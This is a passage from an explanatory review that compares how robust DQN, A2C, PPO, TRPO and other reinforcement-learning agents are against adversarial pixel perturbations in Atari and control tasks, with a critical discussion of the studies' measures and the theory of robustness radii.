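| Breakout | 9.6% | 9.2% | 8.3% | 9.5% |
| Chopper Command | 11.3% | 12.1% | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| Qbert | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Seaquest | 0.7% | 2.3% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Space Invaders | 12.3% | 11.5% | 9.5% | 9.0% |

(The Qbert figure for PPO assumes a normal return of 24,584, which He and colleagues give in their text. Their results table has 2,459, but that must be a slip, since a weak version of their own attack left the same agent with 6,340 points.)

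The DQN agent finished with the fewest points on all five games, but it had also started with the fewest on four of them. It kept the smallest share of its normal return of any agent on Chopper Command and Seaquest, but the largest on Breakout and Space Invaders.

The attack was probably too strong to show differences between the agents. Its budget was about 0.009 per input, nine times the 0.001 that was enough to halve many returns in 2017. Under FGSM, the four agents scored between 123 and 150 on Space Invaders and between 17 and 78 on Seaquest, below the 179 and 110 points measured for random play in 2013. TRPO has now been tested twice, but the second test used a strength at which every algorithm fails. The 2017 finding that TRPO held up better than DQN at small budgets is therefore still supported only by the original experiment.

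He and colleagues also ran PA-AD, the attack with a trained director, and got a different order. PPO scored lowest of the four on Chopper Command (579 points, against 784 to 1,335 for the others), Qbert and Space Invaders, but highest on Breakout and Seaquest. On Pong, the TRPO and PPO agents lost by only about 10 points while DQN lost by 21. This doesn't show a clear advantage for the two trust-region-style methods, because FGSM brought both of them to about −20. PA-AD has to train a new director for each victim, and on Pong the directors for TRPO and PPO evidently produced weaker attacks than a single gradient step.

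Transfer attacks gave no clear ranking either. He and colleagues computed FGSM perturbations on substitute agents whose networks differed from the victims': A2C for Pong, ACER (another actor-critic method) for Chopper Command and Seaquest, and ACKTR for Qbert. On Pong, the perturbations lowered no agent's score by more than 1.5 points. All four agents kept between 30% and 34% of their normal return on Breakout, and between 56% and 61% on Chopper Command. The transfer figures for Seaquest, Qbert and Space Invaders are unusable because most of the averages match the white-box ones to the second decimal place, which cannot be a coincidence. Qbert was the only game with an ACKTR substitute, so there are no usable results for transfer from ACKTR.

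He et al. also tested all four algorithms on Pong with several defences. With the SA-DQN penalty added to training, FGSM lowered the PPO agent's score by 0.2 points, the DQN agent's by 1.5 and the TRPO agent's by 1.6. Under PA-AD, PPO still won by 1.3 points on average, while DQN lost by 1.4, A3C by 3.4 and TRPO by 8.1. With a median filter, which blurs each screen before the agent sees it, TRPO instead did best under PA-AD with 11.3 points and PPO did worst with 9.0. Here too, it is uncertain how well each PA-AD attacker had learned.

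### A2C and PPO under constant attack

Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, compared A2C with PPO directly. They used FGSM to attack trained agents from the public RL Baselines3 Zoo collection on Asteroids, BeamRider, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Qbert, RoadRunner, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

Fujimoto and colleagues modelled the experiment on a car crash test. Each agent played 100 games, with the attack running from the 50th game to the end. A control run used the same random seed without an attack, so the two runs match until the attack begins, and any later difference is an effect of the attack. The researchers added up these differences, in points, over the second half of the run. They repeated the procedure with ten seeds, which change the games played but not the training, so each algorithm's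 results still come from one trained agent per Atari game.

PPO generally did as badly as A2C or worse. On Qbert and Space Invaders, it lost far more than A2C at the highest budgets. On Asteroids and RoadRunner, the A2C agent lost nothing and may have gained slightly. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the public A2C agents withstand constant attack better than the PPO agents, and they see signs that PPO had overfitted to undisturbed screens.

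However, they measure the points lost under attack, which favours A2C. In the collection's own benchmark, PPO scores higher than A2C on every Atari game without an attack, so it has more points to lose. Suppose that a PPO agent normally scores 2,000 points and keeps 40% under attack, while an A2C agent normally scores 1,000 and keeps 10%. The PPO agent loses 1,200 points and the A2C agent 900, so PPO looks more fragile, although it keeps a larger share of its score and has 800 points left against A2C's 100. The measure that Lin and colleagues used in 2017, the points left under attack, has the opposite bias. Exact shares cannot be read from the curves that Fujimoto and colleagues plot, so the size of this effect is unknown.

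In another experiment, the attacker perturbed a screen only when a random number exceeded a threshold. Fujimoto and colleagues then fitted a trend to each agent's scores and extrapolated it over the next 100 episodes, with a 99% prediction interval. PPO's forecast was clearly higher than A2C's on Pong. It was also higher on the other games, but the intervals overlapped.

Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that PPO recovers when it sees clean screens between attacks. A simpler explanation is that PPO normally plays better, and an agent that sees many clean frames plays partly at its normal level. The overlap between prediction intervals is also weaker evidence of a tie than it seems, because these intervals show where individual future results may fall, not how precisely we know the average. Two agents with clearly different averages can therefore have overlapping intervals.

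### What a budget of 0.5 means

The agents deviated clearly from their normal play only when ε was 0.5 or more. Fujimoto and colleagues do not state the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.5 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to half the brightness range, 500 times the 0.001 that Huang and colleagues used in 2017. If they run from 0 to 255, the limit is half a brightness level, or 0.5/255 ≈ 0.002 of the range, about twice what Huang and colleagues used.

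The software does not show whether the perturbation budget is on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 255. Fujimoto and colleagues computed the perturbations with torchattacks, which expects pixel values between 0 and 1 and clips its results to that range, and this suggests the 0 to 1 scale. However, the agents come from Stable-Baselines3, which stores frames as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and divides them by 255 just before passing them to the network. Anyone combining the two has to convert the images at some point, and the meaning of the budget depends on where they do it.

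The size of the damage suggests that the perturbation budgets are on the 0 to 255 scale. In 2017, Kos and Song found that random noise of up to 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale severely degraded an A3C agent. A budget of 0.5 on that scale would let an attacker turn any screen uniformly grey, so two agents that played more or less normally up to that point would have been remarkably robust. On the 0 to 255 scale, 0.5 is where vanilla agents start to fail in other studies. If the software rounded the perturbed frames to whole numbers, that would also explain the threshold, because rounding erases any change smaller than half a level.

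The A2C results on RoadRunner fit neither scale well. The agent that Sun and colleagues attacked lost 73% of its return at a budget of 0.002, while the public agent lost nothing at any budget. The two agents were trained differently, which could explain the gap, but so could a fault in the attack, such as a gradient computed on wrongly scaled images.

A2C and PPO faced the same budgets, so they can be compared on either scale, but the scale changes what the comparison means. If the budgets were on the 0 to 255 scale, PPO was at least as fragile as A2C under small perturbations of the kind used in 2017. If they were on the 0 to 1 scale, the experiment shows how the agents cope with screens that would look badly damaged to a person, and it has little to do with the 2017 ranking.

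### A few pixels and no gradient

Qu and colleagues limited the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. Their attacker can set between one and ten pixels to any brightness. It cannot see the network's weights and can only submit a screen and read the probabilities the network returns. They tested DQN, A2C, ACKTR and PPO2, a version of PPO from OpenAI's published code, on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and BeamRider. They again used public agents, each trained for 40 million steps with the same network, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

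The attacker looks for pixels that make this quantity positive:

D = (highest probability among the other actions) − (probability of the original action)

If an agent gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.3, D = 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. If changing a pixel shifts these probabilities to 0.42 and 0.45, D rises to +0.03. An agent that always takes its most probable action then moves right, and the search can stop. Qu and colleagues search with a genetic algorithm that starts from ten random choices of pixels and brightness values, keeps the best ones, mixes and slightly changes them, and repeats this for up to 400 tries per screen.

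An 84 × 84 screen has 7,056 pixels with 256 possible brightness values each, so there are about 1.8 million possible one-pixel changes. The search tries at most 400 of them, or about 0.02%. When it fails, the agent may be robust on that screen, or the search may have missed a change that would have worked, so the results are a lower limit on how fragile the agents are.

With one changed pixel on Breakout, the agents of all four algorithms lost more than half of their return. On most games, four pixels or fewer were enough to make the agents fail almost completely. The order of the algorithms varied from game to game:

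- On Qbert, two pixels brought the DQN agent from 10,000 points to 0.
- On Space Invaders, the A2C agent started with more points than the DQN agent and lost them faster.
- On Pong and Seaquest, PPO's return fell soonest as the attacker struck more frames, and DQN's held up the longest.

The Pong and Seaquest results come from a separate experiment, in which the attacker could change four pixels but only in selected frames. For each frame, the attacker computes the entropy of the action probabilities, divided by its maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1, and attacks if this value is below a threshold. On Pong, the value is low when the ball is near the paddle, where a wrong move is damaging. Qu and colleagues raised the threshold in steps from 0 (no frames attacked) to 1 (all frames attacked).

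Qu and colleagues suspect that DQN did so well on Pong and Seaquest because its probabilities come from a softmax over Q-values. These probabilities are spread more evenly, so fewer of its frames fall below any given threshold.

This effect can be strong. With four actions, a policy-gradient agent that gives its most likely action 97% and the others 1% each has a normalised entropy of 0.12. A DQN agent with Q-values of 2.0, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.5 gets probabilities of 34%, 23%, 23% and 21%, and its normalised entropy is 0.99. An attacker that acts only when normalised entropy is below 0.5 attacks the first agent and leaves the second alone, although the second may be just as sure of its move and just as easy to fool.

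The attacker could remove this protection by dividing the Q-values by 0.1 before the softmax. The same agent would then have a normalised entropy of 0.16, and the attacker would attack. This changes only an arbitrary number in the attacker's rule, not the network or how it plays. DQN's steady scores on Pong and Seaquest are therefore no evidence that it is more robust than PPO.

This problem is less likely to affect the Qbert and Space Invaders results. Qu and colleagues set the threshold there at the average entropy of all frames. If they averaged each agent's frames separately, which they do not specify, then some of every agent's frames fell below the threshold, and even a DQN agent with high entropy throughout would have been attacked. The results still differ between the two games on whether DQN or a policy-gradient agent is weaker.

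DQN was not always robust under the selection rule, either. On Breakout, the DQN agent's score fell from 224 to 13.7 when the attacker changed one pixel in only six frames of an average game. The PPO agent also lost much of its score, after 27 attacked frames. This comparison also depends on the softmax, and a game of Breakout ends sooner when the agent plays badly, which keeps the number of attacked frames low.

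This is the only experiment that directly tests attacks on ACKTR agents; the other studies use ACKTR only as a tool of the attacker. ACKTR did no better than the other algorithms. With four pixels changed on Breakout, the ACKTR, A2C and PPO agents all scored 0 once the threshold passed 0.3. On Qbert, no agent scored more than 2,000 points once the threshold passed 0.6, and PPO, which had started at 14,000, lost the most.

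The attack used by Qu and colleagues can change a pixel from black to white, so it is closer to the ℓ1 attack of 2017 than to FGSM with a small budget for every input. DQN's disadvantage in 2017 was clearest under small-budget FGSM. The mixed order that Qu and colleagues found therefore does not contradict the earlier ranking, but it shows that the ranking does not extend to every kind of attack.

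### How much a wrong move costs

An agent can lose points under attack because its actions are easy to change or because it copes badly with the consequences of a changed action. FGSM experiments measure both effects together. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, tried to measure only the second.

Behzadan and Hsu used CartPole, not an Atari game. The agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and it receives four numbers (the position and speed of the cart, the angle of the pole and the speed of its tip) instead of an image. It earns one point per step, up to 500, and the episode ends if the pole tilts too far. Behzadan and Hsu assumed that the attacker can always make the agent take its worst action. They trained a second agent to decide when to force that action, with a one-point penalty each time.

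The experiments measure how many forced moves it takes to ruin an episode, and how many points the agent loses if the attacker can force only five moves.

| Agent | Forced moves to cost about 490 points | Points lost with up to five forced moves |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.95 | 462.5 |
| PPO | 7.72 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 224 |

The DQN agent was the weakest on both measures and the A2C agent the strongest. The differences in the middle column are less than two moves, but the gap in scores with five forced moves is large. The DQN agent kept about 37 of its 500 points, the PPO agent about 232 and the A2C agent 276. Five wrong pushes nearly always toppled the DQN agent's pole, while the other two agents could often recover.

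Behzadan and Hsu trained the DQN agent for 100,000 steps, the A2C agent for 500,000 and the PPO agent for a million, so DQN's weakness may come from having had the least training, a doubt that also applies to the 2017 comparison. They also describe only one agent per algorithm. The experiment therefore suggests a possible cause for the ranking but does not confirm the ranking itself. A DQN agent might do worse under FGSM even if its actions were no easier to change, because it has less margin for error. Nobody has yet repeated the measurement on Atari, where the attacker would have to choose among up to 18 actions and a mistake may matter only many steps later.

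### A PPO agent that scores better under attack

PPO appears to be the most robust algorithm by a wide margin in *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026). The benchmark tested DQN, PPO and SAC, an actor-critic method mostly used for continuous controls such as steering. The agents landed a small spacecraft in LunarLander and drove a car through traffic in Highway-v0. Both tasks give the agent a short list of numbers, 8 for LunarLander and 25 for Highway-v0.

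Mohan and colleagues attacked each agent at budgets from 0 to 0.05. They summarized each agent's results as the area under its curve of return against budget, divided by the area it would have had without an attack. A value of 1 means the attack did no harm, and 0.8 means the agent lost a fifth of its return on average over the range.

On LunarLander, the DQN agent scored 0.79 under FGSM and 0.85 under PGD. The PPO agent scored 1.28 and 1.43, so it collected more points under attack than without one. Mohan and colleagues warn that this is not genuine robustness. Their PPO agent had learned the task badly, with a best average training return of 122.5 compared with 273.4 for DQN, and they think small perturbations acted as noise that happened to improve its play.

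The measure adds to the distortion because it divides by the unattacked return, so small changes swing a weaker agent's ratio more, in either direction. If an agent that averages 20 points gains 6 by luck, its ratio is 1.3, while the same gain gives an agent that averages 250 a ratio of 1.02. Some of the defences that Mohan and colleagues tried brought the same PPO agent's ratio to about −17, while the DQN agent's lowest was about −2.

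On Highway-v0, PPO scored exactly 1.000 under all three attacks, both without a defence and with each of the six defences in the results table, even though two of those defences cut SAC's score by more than two thirds. An agent that responds to what it sees should show at least a small change in some of these 21 cases. Most likely this agent had learned to take the same action whatever the input, so no perturbation could change its choice. Mohan and colleagues do not discuss this possibility and describe Highway-v0 as largely robust to attack.

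## Which games proved most and least fragile

A Pong agent can lose at most 42 points, while a RoadRunner agent can lose more than 40,000. To compare games, one can measure how much of the agent's lead over random play an attack removes:

loss = (clean return − attacked return) / (clean return − random return)

The clean return is the agent's return without an attack. A loss of 0% means that the attack did no harm, and 100% means that the agent plays no better than random. The loss can exceed 100% because an agent can play worse than random.

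### Seven DQN games on one scale

The table applies this formula to the seven vanilla DQN agents that Sun and colleagues attacked in 2021. Most of the random scores come from *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025), a paper on reusing training data. The Seaquest score comes from *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the software that most Atari research uses. For Tutankham, the table counts random play as zero, the lowest possible score, so the losses there are minimum values. The MinQ attack pushes the agent towards the action its own network rates lowest.

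| Game | Budget | Random play | Loss, MinBest | Loss, MinQ | Loss, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | −20.7 | 74% | 17% | 101% |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 65% | 56% | 74% |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 200 | 64% | 88% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 107.9 | 65% | 40% | 79% |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 227.8 | 58% | 49% | 98% |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 0 (assumed) | 87% | 61% | 100% |
| Boxing | 0.001 | −1.5 | 44% | 8% | 79% |

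The choice of random scores hardly matters here. *Atari-5* (2022) lists 0.05 for Boxing instead of −1.5, and using that value raises the MinBest loss from 44% to 45%. The choice would matter for a weak agent on Asteroids, where the three publications give random scores of 719, 871 and 1,527.

The budgets differ between games, but some games can still be ranked if damage grows with the budget. Under MinBest, Boxing was the least fragile of the seven games, because its agent lost the least despite facing the largest budget. Alien was the next least fragile. Pong was more fragile than five of the other games, because its agent lost more than theirs although its budget was the smallest. Tutankham's agent lost more than Pong's, but its budget was almost four times as large, so the order of these two is unclear. Freeway, Seaquest and RoadRunner are too close to separate, especially since each result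 comes from one trained agent.

The order changes with the attack. Under MinQ, the Pong agent lost 17%, while the RoadRunner agent lost 88%. This may be because forcing one particular action takes a larger change than forcing any action other than the best one, and a change of 0.0002 was often too small to do that in Pong. Under PA-AD, the Freeway agent lost slightly less than the Boxing agent, though at a smaller budget, so Boxing is no longer clearly the least fragile game.

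### What makes a game fragile

In some games, a few moments decide the score. In Pong, most paddle movements matter little until the ball arrives, so attacks timed by the critic's value estimate work well. Breakout is more extreme. About six one-pixel attacks per game, in games averaging 535 frames, erased 95% of the lead that Qu and colleagues' DQN agent had over random play. Breakout gives the player five lives, so this is roughly one attacked frame per life.

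Games also differ in whether the agent can make up for a mistake. When the paddle misses in Breakout, the agent loses a life and all the points it could still have scored with that life. In all six games that Qu and colleagues tested, play ended sooner as they attacked more frames. Freeway and Boxing have no lives. In Freeway, the player walks a chicken across a busy road, scoring a point for each crossing before time runs out, and a car only pushes the chicken back. In Boxing, a missed punch loses a chance to score, but the next chance comes soon. The DQN agents on these two games were among the three that lost the least under PA-AD. This protection is limited, though, since *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* reports a score of 0 for a vanilla DQN agent on Freeway at a budget of 1/255, more than ten times the one in the table.

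Pong's place near the top of the table suggests that its duplicate actions give little protection. One random switch in five would change nothing, but an attack does not switch actions at random. If the network rates "up" and "up and fire" almost equally on every screen, a perturbation that lowers one rating also lowers the other, and the agent ends up moving down or standing still. This fits the map of Pong actions in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, which was still fragmented after Kos and Song had merged the duplicates.

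Having fewer actions does not protect agents much either. Sun and colleagues note that the SA-DQN experiments allowed only six actions per game, and four in Pong, out of up to 18 in the full game. The vanilla agents in those experiments still fell to the minimum score on Pong at a perturbation of 1/255.

A high random-play score affects how large the damage looks more than how easily the agent is fooled. In the 2026 experiments by He and colleagues, the four Chopper Command agents kept a larger share of their clean returns under FGSM than the agents on most other games. But they scored only 401 to 470 points, compared with 811 for random play. Measured against random play, the DQN agent's loss was 115%, the highest of the six games. An attacked agent can do worse than a random one because the attack keeps steering it away from good moves, which a random player sometimes makes by luck. Chopper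 Command was also the game where DQN did not stand out in 2017, perhaps because the high random score left less room for differences.

These explanations fit the results, but none of the studies changed one property of a game while keeping the rest the same. An experiment could, for example, give the Breakout player more lives or remove the duplicate actions from Pong.

### Attacks that do nothing or help

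The A2C agents of Fujimoto and colleagues lost no points under FGSM on Asteroids and RoadRunner. Random play does unusually well on Asteroids. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, it scored 1,527 points, while five early learning methods scored between 591 and 907. If the A2C agent played only slightly better than random, an attack had little room to lower its score. This does not explain the RoadRunner result, because random play scores only 200 points there.

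An attack can also raise the score by correcting a mistake that the agent was about to make. Suppose that the agent's first choice is right in a share p of the moments that matter, and that its second choice is right in a share q of the remaining ones. An attack that always forces the second choice makes the agent right in a share (1 − p) × q. This is an improvement only if

p < q / (1 + q)

With q = 0.6, the attack helps an agent that is right less than 37.5% of the time. An agent that is right 90% of the time would be right only 6% of the time under attack.

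A weak attack can help even a good agent because it changes the action only when the top two choices are nearly tied, which is when the agent is most often wrong. For example, an agent might choose correctly in 900 of 1,000 important moments. In 100 of those 1,000 moments, the top two actions are nearly tied, and the first choice is right 45 times and the second 50 times. An attack that flips only these 100 choices raises the number of correct choices from 900 to 905.

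*The Arcade Learning Environment* reports a similar effect without any attack. It compares a player that repeats one action throughout the game with one that mostly does so but sometimes picks a random action. The occasional random actions raised the score from 160 to 451 on Seaquest and from 140 to 314 on Alien, but lowered it from 650 to 338 on Asterix. Departing from a poor rule at random moments can therefore help a lot in some games. Mohan and colleagues suspect the same of their LunarLander agent.

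The gains of robustly trained agents on Freeway are smaller and may be chance. In the 2025 retest, RADIAL-DQN scored 33.1 without an attack and 33.3 under both PGD and MinBest at 1/255, while WocaR-DQN rose from 30.8 to 31.0. The retest also calculated that no attack within this budget could change RADIAL-DQN's action on 99.8% of Freeway frames, so a difference of 0.2 points over 50 games is more likely to be luck.

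The gains on RoadRunner are larger in points but no more convincing. Sun and colleagues tested a RADIAL-DQN agent whose score rose from 39,102 to 41,824 under MinBest, but also to 41,584 under random changes. Its score without an attack varied by 13,727 points from game to game, so a 50-game average is uncertain by about 1,900 points.

Freeway also shows how an attack can stop doing more damage as its budget grows. A version of SA-DQN that uses PGD during training scored 33.6 without an attack. Under MinBest it scored 21.1, 21.3 and 21.8 at budgets of 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, a player that repeats a single action on Freeway scores 21.0. The attacked agent may simply have kept walking forward regardless of traffic, which would explain why larger MinBest budgets did no more damage. Ten-step PGD at 5/255 cut the score further, to 7.6.

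### Whether the order holds elsewhere

The A2C agents that Sun and colleagues attacked partly confirm the DQN order. Under MinBest, the A2C agent on Breakout lost 76% and the one on Pong 59%, both at a budget of 0.0005. The Tutankham and Alien agents lost 46% and 40% at 0.001. RoadRunner (74% at 0.002) and Seaquest (85% at 0.005) are hard to rank against the others because their budgets were much larger. Among the five games that both algorithms played, only two pairs can be ranked for both. Pong and Tutankham were each more fragile than Alien, for DQN and A2C alike.

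The white-box attack of He and colleagues was too strong to rank the games by fragility, with DQN agents losing between 91% on Breakout and 115% on Chopper Command. Their transfer attacks showed clearer differences between games. All four kinds of agent lost least on Pong (2% to 4%), more on Chopper Command (51% to 56%) and most on Breakout (67% to 70%). This order is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from Pong's fragility under white-box attacks, but the substitute agents were not the same for every game, which may explain part of the difference.

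The 2025 retest attacked every game at the same budgets, so its results can be compared more directly across games. The table converts the defended DQN agents' lowest returns at 5/255 into normalised losses.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 97% | 8% | 17% | 94% |
| RADIAL-DQN | 39% | 12% | 46% | 50% |
| WocaR-DQN | 1% | 6% | 21% | 85% |
| CAR-DQN | 0% | 17% | 12% | 69% |

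RoadRunner was the most fragile game for three of the four agents and a close second for SA-DQN. No agent lost more than 17% on Freeway. Pong was either the most fragile game or one of the least, depending on the agent. At 3/255, the vanilla A3C agent of Oikarinen and colleagues also lost the most on RoadRunner but nothing on Pong.

Pong's ranking varies between agents because its score tends to collapse all at once. Between 3/255 and 5/255, the A3C agent and SA-DQN both went from winning every point to losing heavily. On RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN declined more gradually, from 45,990 points at 1/255 to 42,162 at 3/255 and 23,248 at 5/255. Pong scores probably collapse abruptly because the agent faces the same few situations in every rally, so a perturbation that makes it miss once will make it miss nearly every time. Vanilla DQN agents collapse at a small fraction of one brightness level, which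 puts Pong near the top of the first table, while CAR-DQN has not collapsed at five levels.

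## Why value-based and policy-gradient agents might differ

How much an agent loses under attack depends partly on the game and partly on the agent. For each screen, the robustness radius is the smallest perturbation budget at which FGSM changes the agent's move. It depends on how far the network scores the preferred action above the alternatives and how steeply that lead changes with the pixels. An explanation for DQN's fragility has to involve one of these properties or something outside the network, such as the reward lost to a wrong move or a weakness in the attack.

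### The robustness radius

Take a screen x on which the agent prefers action k, and a rival action b. Let f stand for the network's outputs. For a DQN agent these are the Q-values, and for a policy-gradient agent they are the logits, the numbers that go into the softmax. The action gap is D(x) = f(k) − f(b). For a small perturbation η,

D(x + η) ≈ D(x) + Σ gᵢηᵢ

where g is the gradient of the gap. As in the derivation of FGSM, the most damaging perturbation within a budget ε is ηᵢ = −ε · sign(gᵢ), which shrinks the gap to D(x) − ε · Σ |gᵢ|. The move changes when this reaches zero, so the radius is

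r = D(x) / Σ |gᵢ|

The denominator is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. With several rival actions, r is the smallest of their ratios, and the action with the smallest ratio is not always the agent's second choice.

Suppose two agents each have 28,224 inputs and an average absolute gradient of 0.01 per input, so both have a gradient norm of 282. If agent A has a gap of 0.1 and agent B has a gap of 1, their radii are 0.00035 and 0.0035, or about 0.09 and 0.9 of one brightness level.

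| Budget | Shift in the gap | Agent A's gap afterwards | Agent B's gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.28 | −0.18 | 0.72 |
| 1/255 | 1.11 | −1.01 | −0.11 |

A perturbation of 0.001, the budget that halved many returns in 2017, changes agent A's move but not agent B's. A perturbation of one brightness level changes both. A real agent's radius, meaning the smallest perturbation that changes its move, varies from screen to screen, and an attack changes the agent's move on the screens where the radius is below the budget.

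The gap alone does not explain an agent's robustness. Multiplying all of agent A's outputs by ten widens its gap to 1, but its gradient also grows tenfold, so the radius stays at 0.00035. The formula's accuracy depends on the linear approximation. Replacing the denominator with the largest gradient norm anywhere within the budget would turn the formula into a guarantee, but that norm is much harder to compute.

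The formula can show what each explanation requires, but the explanations can't be checked directly because the comparisons of DQN with A3C, TRPO and PPO report returns and not gaps or gradient norms.

### The training loss

An image classifier usually trains on cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the correct label's logit rises above the others. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.127 and a gap of 5 gives 0.007, so training keeps widening the gap after the answer is already correct. DQN's loss compares each Q-value only with its own target. Sun and colleagues argue in an appendix that DQN agents are fragile because nothing in their training pushes the values of different actions apart. If the two networks are about equally sensitive to their inputs, it then takes a larger perturbation to change the classifier's decision than the DQN agent's.

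The DQN loss depends little on whether the network ranks the actions correctly. Suppose a Pong agent will win a point after 50 decisions if it makes the best move now, and after 51 if it makes the second-best. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true Q-values are 0.605 and 0.599. A network that outputs 0.602 for both does not rank the best move above the second-best, yet each output is off by only 0.003 and adds about 0.00001 to the squared error.

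Policy-gradient training can amplify the same small advantage. According to *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, a PPO update is, apart from the clipping, a step towards action probabilities proportional to exp(A/w), where A is the action's advantage and w is the weight of the entropy bonus. With w = 0.01, an advantage of 0.006 becomes a logit lead of 0.6, which makes the better action 1.8 times as probable as the other.

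This hundredfold stretch does not enlarge the radius if the gradient grows by the same factor. It can still help if the network's errors don't grow with it. An error of 0.05 is about eight times a Q-value lead of 0.006, but only a twelfth of a logit lead of 0.6. Whether trained networks make errors of similar size in Q-values and logits is an open question.

To support their argument, Sun and colleagues attacked a DQN agent on Pong and a similarly designed classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each image they picked a random wrong answer and ran 100 steps of PGD towards it, with a budget of 0.005, or 1.3 brightness levels. The attack succeeded every time against the DQN agent and 15% of the time against the classifier.

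The difference is large, but the loss is not the only thing that changed. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, while the stack of screens that their DQN agents receive has 28,224. Unless the researchers enlarged the photographs, which they do not mention, the attacker had about nine times as many inputs to change on Pong. Pong also has duplicate actions, so about one random target in five had the same effect as the agent's own choice and probably almost the same Q-value. The main limitation is that the comparison includes no policy-gradient agent, so it may show why game-playing agents are more fragile than classifiers, but not why DQN agents are more fragile than A3C agents.

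CAR-DQN addresses another weakness of the DQN loss. A small average error can hide large errors on a few screens within an attacker's reach. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* proves this for an example environment. For any target δ, however small, there is a Q-function with an average error of at most δ that picks a bad action on only a small share of states, proportional to δ. Yet every state has one of these bad states within the attacker's budget.

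A Q-function can have a low average error and still be vulnerable to small perturbations. In a simplified example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the attacker can change it by at most 0.001. The Q-function is wrong by 1 inside 500 strips, each 0.00001 wide and spaced 0.002 apart, and exact elsewhere. The strips cover 0.5% of the states, so the average error is 0.005 and the agent plays almost perfectly. But every state is within 0.001 of a strip, so the attacker can always reach one.

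The second half of the theorem assumes that the largest error, rather than the average, is at most δ. If δ is small enough, the attackable states have a total width of about 2ε. They lie within ε of the point where the best action really changes, and no amount of training could remove them.

In practice nobody knows the true Q-values, so training reduces the Bellman error, the difference between the network's estimates and its own targets. A further theorem states that a small maximum Bellman error keeps the estimates close to the true values everywhere, but a small average one does not. This guarantee is loose because, by a standard argument, the estimates differ from the true values by at most the largest Bellman error divided by 1 − γ, or 100 times that error when γ = 0.99. For this bound to protect a lead of 0.006, the Bellman error would have to be below 0.00003 on every possible input.

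These theorems prove that a fragile network with a low average error can exist, but not that DQN training produces one. To test this, the same researchers trained DQN agents with three losses and attacked them with ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 1/255. The agents that minimised the average absolute or average squared error scored −21 on Pong, no more than 27 on BankHeist and 0 on RoadRunner. The agent that approximately minimised the maximum error scored 21 on Pong, 1,356.5 on BankHeist and 48,230 on RoadRunner.

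But unlike the others, that agent had also trained on the worst perturbed version of each screen. In another of the group's experiments, an agent trained on the worst perturbed screens but gave every example in the batch equal weight. It kept 36,760 of its 40,890 points on RoadRunner and 1,316 of 1,326 on BankHeist. So most of the protection came from training the agent to match the clean screen's target on the worst perturbed screen, and little came from emphasizing the largest errors in a batch.

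The theory is not specific to DQN either, because the 2025 paper extends it to PPO and to REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, found such fragility in practice. On four simulated robot tasks, standard policy-gradient training produced agents that averaged between 3,081 and 5,381 points. The strongest of six attacks reduced their scores to between −3,107 and 336. The robots' inputs are short lists of numbers and the attack budgets are not comparable with those on Atari, but the policy-gradient loss did not protect these agents.

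Sun and colleagues trained an A2C agent on BankHeist with a penalty like SA-DQN's. Under PA-AD at 1/255, this agent kept 81% of its return, while the vanilla A2C agent kept 36%. Experiments have thus shown that a better loss makes both kinds of agent more robust. The ordinary DQN loss plausibly produces less robust agents than the ordinary policy-gradient loss, but the experiments with DQN and A2C did not isolate this effect.

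### Sampled actions

Suppose an agent has two actions, and the logit of the one it prefers is 2 higher than the other. The table shows how often the agent still chooses that action after an attack changes this difference, both when it always takes its top action, as DQN does, and when it samples.

| Shift | Lead afterwards | Top action only | Sampled action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% | 88% |
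| 1.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 62% |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0% | 38% |
| 6 | −4.0 | 0% | 2% |

Sampling actions lowers the agent's score somewhat under weak attacks and preserves some of it in a narrow range of stronger ones. It could make a policy-gradient agent look more robust at perturbation budgets just above the radius, but it cannot change the radius.

Sampling is unlikely to be the main cause, because the A3C agent of Oikarinen and colleagues withstood PGD at 1/255 without sampling, while the A2C agents of Sun and colleagues sampled their actions and lost much of their return under smaller perturbations. The separate effect of sampling on Atari is untested, since none of these comparisons ran the same trained agent with and without sampling under the same attack.

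### Entropy and exploration

The entropy bonus in A3C and PPO discourages very confident policies, but this doesn't necessarily make an agent easier to fool. If action probabilities are proportional to exp(A/w), where A is the advantage and w is the entropy weight, the top action's lead in the logits is the difference in advantage between the top two actions, divided by w. Doubling w from 0.01 to 0.02 therefore halves the lead. If the gradient of that lead with respect to the input also halves, the perturbation needed to change the agent's preferred action stays the same size.

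Exploration could also help because an agent that often makes odd moves in training sees the positions that follow and may learn to recover from them. Oikarinen and colleagues credited A3C's more random training for this reason. The radius would be no larger, but each changed move would do less harm. The CartPole experiment by Behzadan and Hsu, in which A2C and PPO agents recovered from forced mistakes better than a DQN agent, is consistent with this explanation.

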